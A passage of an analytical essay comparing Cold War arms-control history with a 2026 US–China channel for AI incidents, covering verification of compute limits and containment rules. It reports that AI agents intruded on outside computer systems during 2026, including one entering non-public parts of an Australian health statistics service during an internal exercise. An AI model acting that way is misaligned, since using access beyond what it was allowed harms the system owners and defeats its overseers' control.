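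The most influential account, *Détente and Confrontation* (1985) by former State Department official Raymond Garthoff, argues that the two governments had never agreed on what détente meant and that each judged the other by standards it did not apply to itself. Documents released since then support him. At the talks in March 1977, Gromyko and Vance both endorsed "equal security", then disagreed about nearly everything it implied. Two weeks earlier, Brezhnev had told Carter in a letter delivered by Dobrynin (1977) that Moscow would always object to questions "beyond the limits of interstate relations". Brezhnev put Carter's public support for Soviet dissidents in this category, while Carter considered human rights a normal part of foreign policy.

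Garthoff's explanation doesn't account for when détente collapsed, since these ideas were just as incompatible in 1972, when détente was flourishing. Their incompatibility explains why each new dispute destroyed so much trust, but something else must have caused the disputes.

A decline in the fear of war is the weakest explanation for the collapse of détente. The public's fear had fallen by 1963, about ten years before détente reached its height, and Americans were becoming more pessimistic just before it ended. It is more plausible that the leaders had grown less afraid. In 1977 Carter risked an agreed framework to seek better terms, and the Soviet leaders who approved the invasion of Afghanistan accepted another quarrel with Washington. Neither side acted as though the failure of arms control might soon lead to war. But this is an inference from their actions, and Brezhnev, at least, had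 wanted SALT II badly.

Garthoff gives the most convincing explanation of why détente was fragile, and American opposition to SALT II best explains why the treaty lacked votes in the Senate before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The invasion made the breakdown in relations much worse. Without it, Carter might still have lost the Senate vote or postponed it, but he would have had no reason to stop grain sales to the Soviet Union or boycott the Moscow Olympics.

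### From START to the end of New START

Carter had told Congress that SALT II was indispensable to deeper cuts in a later treaty, a claim that the Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* presented alongside opposing views. Strictly, he was wrong, because the cuts came without ratification, but they took twelve years. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules and 1,600 missiles and bombers. It also capped the total weight that each side's ballistic missiles could carry at 3,600 metric tons, according to the State Department's *START Treaty*. This cap directly addressed the large Soviet missiles that had worried Jackson. Unlike the SALT agreements, START I provided for on-site inspections.

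START I expired in December 2009. New START, which took effect in February 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In the 1970s the Minuteman III force alone carried 1,650 warheads. The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020, and they never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the limits.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, President Putin had proposed that both sides keep to its central limits for another year. President Trump first called this a good idea, but on the day the treaty expired he wrote that he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead. *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (Antonov, Trevelyan and Landay, 2026) reported this as a refusal, but Washington never formally answered the Russian offer. Liang (2026),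 in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, quotes the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, promising restraint "only as long as the United States does not exceed the above limits".

After October 1977, and again from 1980 to 1986, the arms limits between the United States and the Soviet Union were expired or unratified, but both governments said they would comply with them. In 2026 only Russia has said it would comply, and a senior American official has suggested that the United States could increase its deployed forces.

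No binding limits have replaced New START. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to carry out their declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In a small sign of movement, Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted.

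Two days later, in *The 700 Club*, Lewis (2026) suggested that each country pledge to stay within New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The latest figures he gives show why this would be easier than limiting warheads.

| | Deployed missiles and bombers | Warheads in the stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 659 (2022) | 3,748 (2023) |
| Russia | 540 (2022) | about 4,600 (2026) |
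| China | about 492 (2025) | more than 600 (2026) |

All three are below 700, so none would have to dismantle anything, and satellites could do the counting. China would still be below the limit, at about 642, even if it loaded every silo it has built. But the pledge would share the main weakness of SALT I, since each country could put more warheads on the missiles it already has. Lewis accepts this because he wants the pledge mainly to buy time for talks.

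## The United States–China channel for AI incidents as a parallel case

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about serious incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI). Some commentators have likened it to the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison is fair in one respect, because in April 1963 Washington and Moscow had also agreed to the idea of a link but not yet decided how it would work. Like the hotline, the AI channel sets no limits on either country, so it leaves open whether they could ever agree on something like the test ban.

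### What the two governments announced

The White House issued a fact sheet late on 25 September, at the end of a state visit by President Xi Jinping. The fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments. China's State Council published nearly the same text the next day, but called the technology AI and put the next exchange "in November".

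"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese announcement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) refers only to artificial intelligence. The difference could matter if someone later argued that the channel covered only the most advanced systems.

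The dialogue on AI began before the channel. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* records that Trump and Xi agreed to government talks about AI when they met in Beijing in May. Officials held a first exchange during trade consultations just before the September summit (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used those meetings to work on the channel.

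The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither has said which channel they would use if an AI system broke into a military network.

### Did the dialogue meet?

It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned, and neither government appears to have announced a session. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. Beijing Daily reported that the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department. On 10 November the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said there had been conversations at a technical level but "we don't have anything to announce", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).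 Abiri (2026) still described the exchange as planned for November in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a 24 November essay for the Chinese news outlet Caixin on what the talks should cover next.

There is no public evidence that the channel is operating. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that as of 17 November nobody had published who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert.

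Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting (2026) says Xi called for keeping AI under human control, but does not mention military decisions, the incident channel or the dialogue. Nine days later, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

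It is too early to call the channel a failure. The hotline agreement was signed about eleven weeks after the Soviets accepted the idea, and the line opened ten weeks later. In early December 2026 the agreement on the AI channel was about ten weeks old. But the hotline's negotiators had exchanged written proposals the year before. A Chinese official involved in the AI talks, by contrast, said that time had been very short and that the two sides had left the specifics for November.

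### The incidents before the agreement

During 2026, AI agents from the American company OpenAI intruded on outside computer systems. Agents carry out tasks on their own, often by using other software. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. CBS News' summit coverage, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), links to a report on six more OpenAI incidents of unexpected or worrying behaviour, though these may not all have been intrusions.

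Trump and Xi had agreed to the dialogue in May, before these incidents, but the incidents may have encouraged the two governments to add a channel for handling them. Fears of catastrophic risks to humanity had also put AI at the top of the summit agenda by mid-September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). As with the hotline, alarming events seem to have hastened something already under discussion.

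### Saying that nobody ordered it

The simplest argument for a channel is that if an AI system from one country breaks into another country's computers, the first government must be able to tell the second that the intrusion was not deliberate.

If the model that entered an Australian government health system in June had entered a Chinese one instead, Chinese security staff might have traced the intrusion to American computers, but they would not have known whether it was espionage or a company's experiment gone wrong. China would also have had more reason to suspect an attack than Australia, which is an American ally. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that the United States and China have no shared criteria for notifying each other and no common understanding of how to respond, so one could misread a technical failure as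 an attack.

The closest Cold War parallel is the American U-2 that strayed into Soviet airspace during the missile crisis. A faster message might have explained the flight in time. An AI agent may finish an intrusion before officials on either side notice it, so the channel would probably be more useful for explaining intrusions than for stopping them.

The other side would also need a reason to believe the explanation, because a government that had ordered the intrusion would call it an accident too. Johnson's hotline messages of June 1967 were useful when they contained facts that Kosygin could check or act on. A message about an AI agent would need similar facts, such as which computers the agent had used and what it had copied. The sender could also announce when it would shut the agent down, and the victim could see whether the activity stopped then. If it did, that would show that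 the sender controlled the agent, but not that the intrusion had been an accident.

Detailed records might also reveal how capable a model was or how its developer had trained it. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder even these.

### The terms compared with 1963 and 1971

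The 1963 memorandum that set up the hotline described the equipment precisely but was vague about when to use the line. The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 was more specific about events, and set out what each government had to report after a nuclear accident.

| | Hotline memorandum, 1963 | Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | AI channel, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to use it | "In time of emergency" | Possible nuclear detonations, alarms on missile warning systems, some missile launches | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents", undefined |
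| Who receives the message | The head of government | The other government, mainly by hotline | Not published |
| Who keeps it running | Each government, continuously | The hotline's operators | Not published |
| Equipment | Cable and radio circuits on named routes, with teletypes | Mainly the hotline | Not published |
| Duty to reply | None | None | Not published |

The 1963 hotline memorandum also lacked such a definition and a reply procedure, and Brezhnev ignored Carter's message about Poland in 1980. These omissions did little harm because hotline messages went between leaders, who could decide for themselves what was urgent. An AI channel would more likely carry reports from technical staff about events whose importance was still uncertain. The staff would need to know in advance what to report and to whom.

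The lack of any published staffing arrangement is more serious. The hotline's operators sent test messages around the clock, so each side knew that somebody was at the other end. Without similar tests, a channel for AI incidents could fail the first time someone needs it.

The 1971 agreement is a better model for the AI channel than the hotline memorandum because the agreement specified which events to report. Chinese thinking seems to be moving in this direction. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, describes what the November talks could settle. The two sides would first define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what to do about a government that failed to report. Bessent has described something simpler,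 a direct way for either government to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models.

A penalty for silence would go beyond the 1971 agreement, under which each government judged for itself whether an event was dangerous enough to report. It would also be hard to apply, since a government that successfully hid an incident would escape it. Yuyuan Tantian also argues that regular reporting is useful even without a crisis, because nobody can work out how the risks are changing without a record of cases. The American and Soviet navies used their yearly reviews of incidents at sea in much the same way.

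### What would an AI test ban limit?

A nuclear explosion is fairly easy to define, but negotiators of an AI agreement would first have to choose what to forbid. Abiri points out that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expects the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. Rules about releases could be valuable, but they would not have covered the intrusion into the Australian system, which happened during an internal exercise.

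The understanding about military decisions limits conduct instead of technology. Both armed forces probably want their commanders to stay in charge anyway, so it requires little change from either. But an outsider cannot tell whether a person approved an attack or just pressed a button when a machine recommended one. The word "major" also lets each government decide which operations count. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar trouble with the phrase "unilateral advantage" after 1972.

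The nearest counterpart to the Limited Test Ban Treaty would be a containment rule. The 1963 treaty allowed its parties to keep testing underground as long as the debris stayed inside their borders. A containment rule would let developers keep training and testing powerful agents, but only on computers that could not reach other people's systems. Neither government has mentioned such a rule in its public statements on the dialogue. Both might accept one, because it would address the kind of accident that has already happened and would not require either country to give up its strongest models.

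The rule would also share the treaty's main weakness. The superpowers kept developing warheads through underground tests for almost three decades, and AI developers could likewise keep building more capable systems in isolation. The rule would also stop applying once a developer released an agent, since people want agents largely to work on real networks.

An agreement to slow development itself would have to limit something developers need, such as computing power. Training a leading model takes a great many specialised chips, and governments could cap how much computing a developer may use for one model. Such a cap would be closer to a comprehensive test ban, and it would raise the same question of how to verify compliance.

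### Checking from outside

If an AI agent entered a country's computer systems, that country might find traces of the intrusion, much as governments could detect an atmospheric nuclear test from its debris. However, debris showed that a nuclear explosion had taken place, while traces of an intrusion may not show whose agent it was or whether it escaped by accident. Intrusions that nobody noticed would not count as violations.

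Satellites could help check a limit on computing power, but they could not verify it alone. Large data centres take a long time to build and use a lot of electricity, so satellites can find them, as they found missile silos in the 1970s. But a photograph does not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, just as a photograph of a silo did not show how many warheads the missile carried.

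Inspectors would need to count smaller sites as well as the biggest ones. Suppose an agreement allowed 5 million chip-days of computing for one model, where a chip-day is one chip running for one day. A site with 100,000 chips would reach the limit in 50 days, and a site with 20,000 chips would reach it in 250. Inspectors would therefore need to know how long the smaller site had been working on the same model.

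Continuing progress would make this harder. Suppose developers halved the computing needed for the same result each year. After five years, a model that once needed 5 million chip-days would need about 156,000 (5 million ÷ 2⁵), and the smaller site could train it in eight days. A fixed limit would soon allow models it was meant to prevent. The two governments could lower the limit every year, but they would then have to monitor more sites, including smaller ones. The missile agreements had a milder version of this problem, because putting multiple warheads on each missile weakened a limit on launchers without violating it.

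Developers can also rent computing power abroad. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne. A treaty would have to cover these data centres too, and some would be in countries that had not signed it.

Reliable checking would therefore probably require visits to data centres or monitoring equipment inside them. That would revive the old argument about whether inspectors are spies, and the most valuable secrets, the models themselves, would be in the building. The test ban's negotiators could leave out underground tests and still sign a useful treaty, but it is harder to identify a part of AI development that outsiders can monitor reliably and that is dangerous enough to be worth banning.

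### Companies and other countries

The AI systems in the 2026 incidents belonged to a company, whereas the planes, submarines and warheads of 1962 all belonged to governments. Before Washington could warn Beijing about an American AI agent, the company would have to notice what the agent was doing, recognise that it was serious and tell the government. An American president might truthfully tell Xi that nobody had ordered an intrusion while knowing almost nothing else about it. The material the two governments have published about the channel doesn't mention companies.

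Each country would need domestic rules requiring developers to report incidents quickly. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that the federal government might be slow to cooperate with China and that California could go first, building trust and creating an institutional framework that others could adopt. Although California could regulate companies within its borders, it could not represent the federal government in a crisis.

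The number of countries is a smaller obstacle than it may appear, at least for now. The test ban worked fairly well without France and China because the three powers that signed it had carried out most of the tests. The United States and China are likewise home to most of the leading AI developers. But models are easier to copy than bombs, and once a developer releases one for download, people anywhere can use it. AsiaOne reports that Bessent has complained about attackers using "dangerous" Chinese models. If those attackers were in a third country, Beijing could truthfully deny responsibility and still be unable to stop them.

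The two governments also disagree about how many countries should take part. Yuyuan Tantian wants more countries to have a say in governing AI. At the time of the Shenzhen summit, Trump rejected global AI regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

### Sceptics in Washington and Beijing

American officials who support the channel are doubtful about going much further. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent, who has done the most to promote the channel, told an audience in New York that "we should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. He also considers American developers' technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Because compliance is difficult to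 verify, a country that kept to a limit on development could fall behind one that cheated. This supports the officials' caution about such limits, but it is a much weaker objection to the channel, which does not require either side to slow down.

In July, Asia Times (2026) described Chinese state media and commentators who thought the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They expected it to tighten controls on Chinese AI even if talks went ahead. The Commerce Department did so three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, though this does not prove that the critics were right about the administration's motive.

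China also has a practical reason to distrust a cap on computing power. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". If he is right, a freeze at present levels could preserve an American advantage, as the missile freeze Johnson proposed in 1964 would have done. Moscow rejected that proposal and accepted a freeze only after it had caught up.

Trade disputes could also disrupt the channel. The first exchange on AI took place alongside trade negotiations, and Bessent has spoken for Washington on both subjects. In September the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, and they were expected to discuss its future in Miami in mid-December. If the truce broke down, either government might suspend the AI dialogue as well. The agreement on incidents at sea was better protected because naval officers ran it, but a political quarrel still prevented one of their meetings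 in 1985.

Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, is more hopeful. He told the Associated Press that regular contact between officials and procedures for managing crises could make stable relations more durable than the friendship between two leaders. This is plausible, but it depends on officials actually meeting.

### An agreement without a missile crisis

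No AI incident so far compares with October 1962. Trump and Xi have not had to wait for each other's messages while their forces prepared for war, so neither has felt the need for a faster way to communicate.

Washington and Beijing accepted an incident channel without a great scare to prompt them and without first settling anything larger. The superpowers had not managed this with the hotline before October 1962. A channel is easy to set up, however, and its value will depend on whether the two governments staff it and use it when an incident is embarrassing. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that they need a habit of talking before such a crisis comes.

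A serious AI incident might make leaders willing to accept limits that they reject now, but it would not solve the problem of verifying compliance. The missile crisis did not end the dispute over inspections, and the limited test ban that followed built on a draft written before the crisis. Working out definitions and verification methods in advance would therefore help anyone seeking an agreement after an AI disaster.

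An incident could also push the two governments further apart. If an American AI agent disabled a Chinese hospital network and Beijing did not believe it was an accident, Chinese leaders might conclude that they needed stronger AI of their own.
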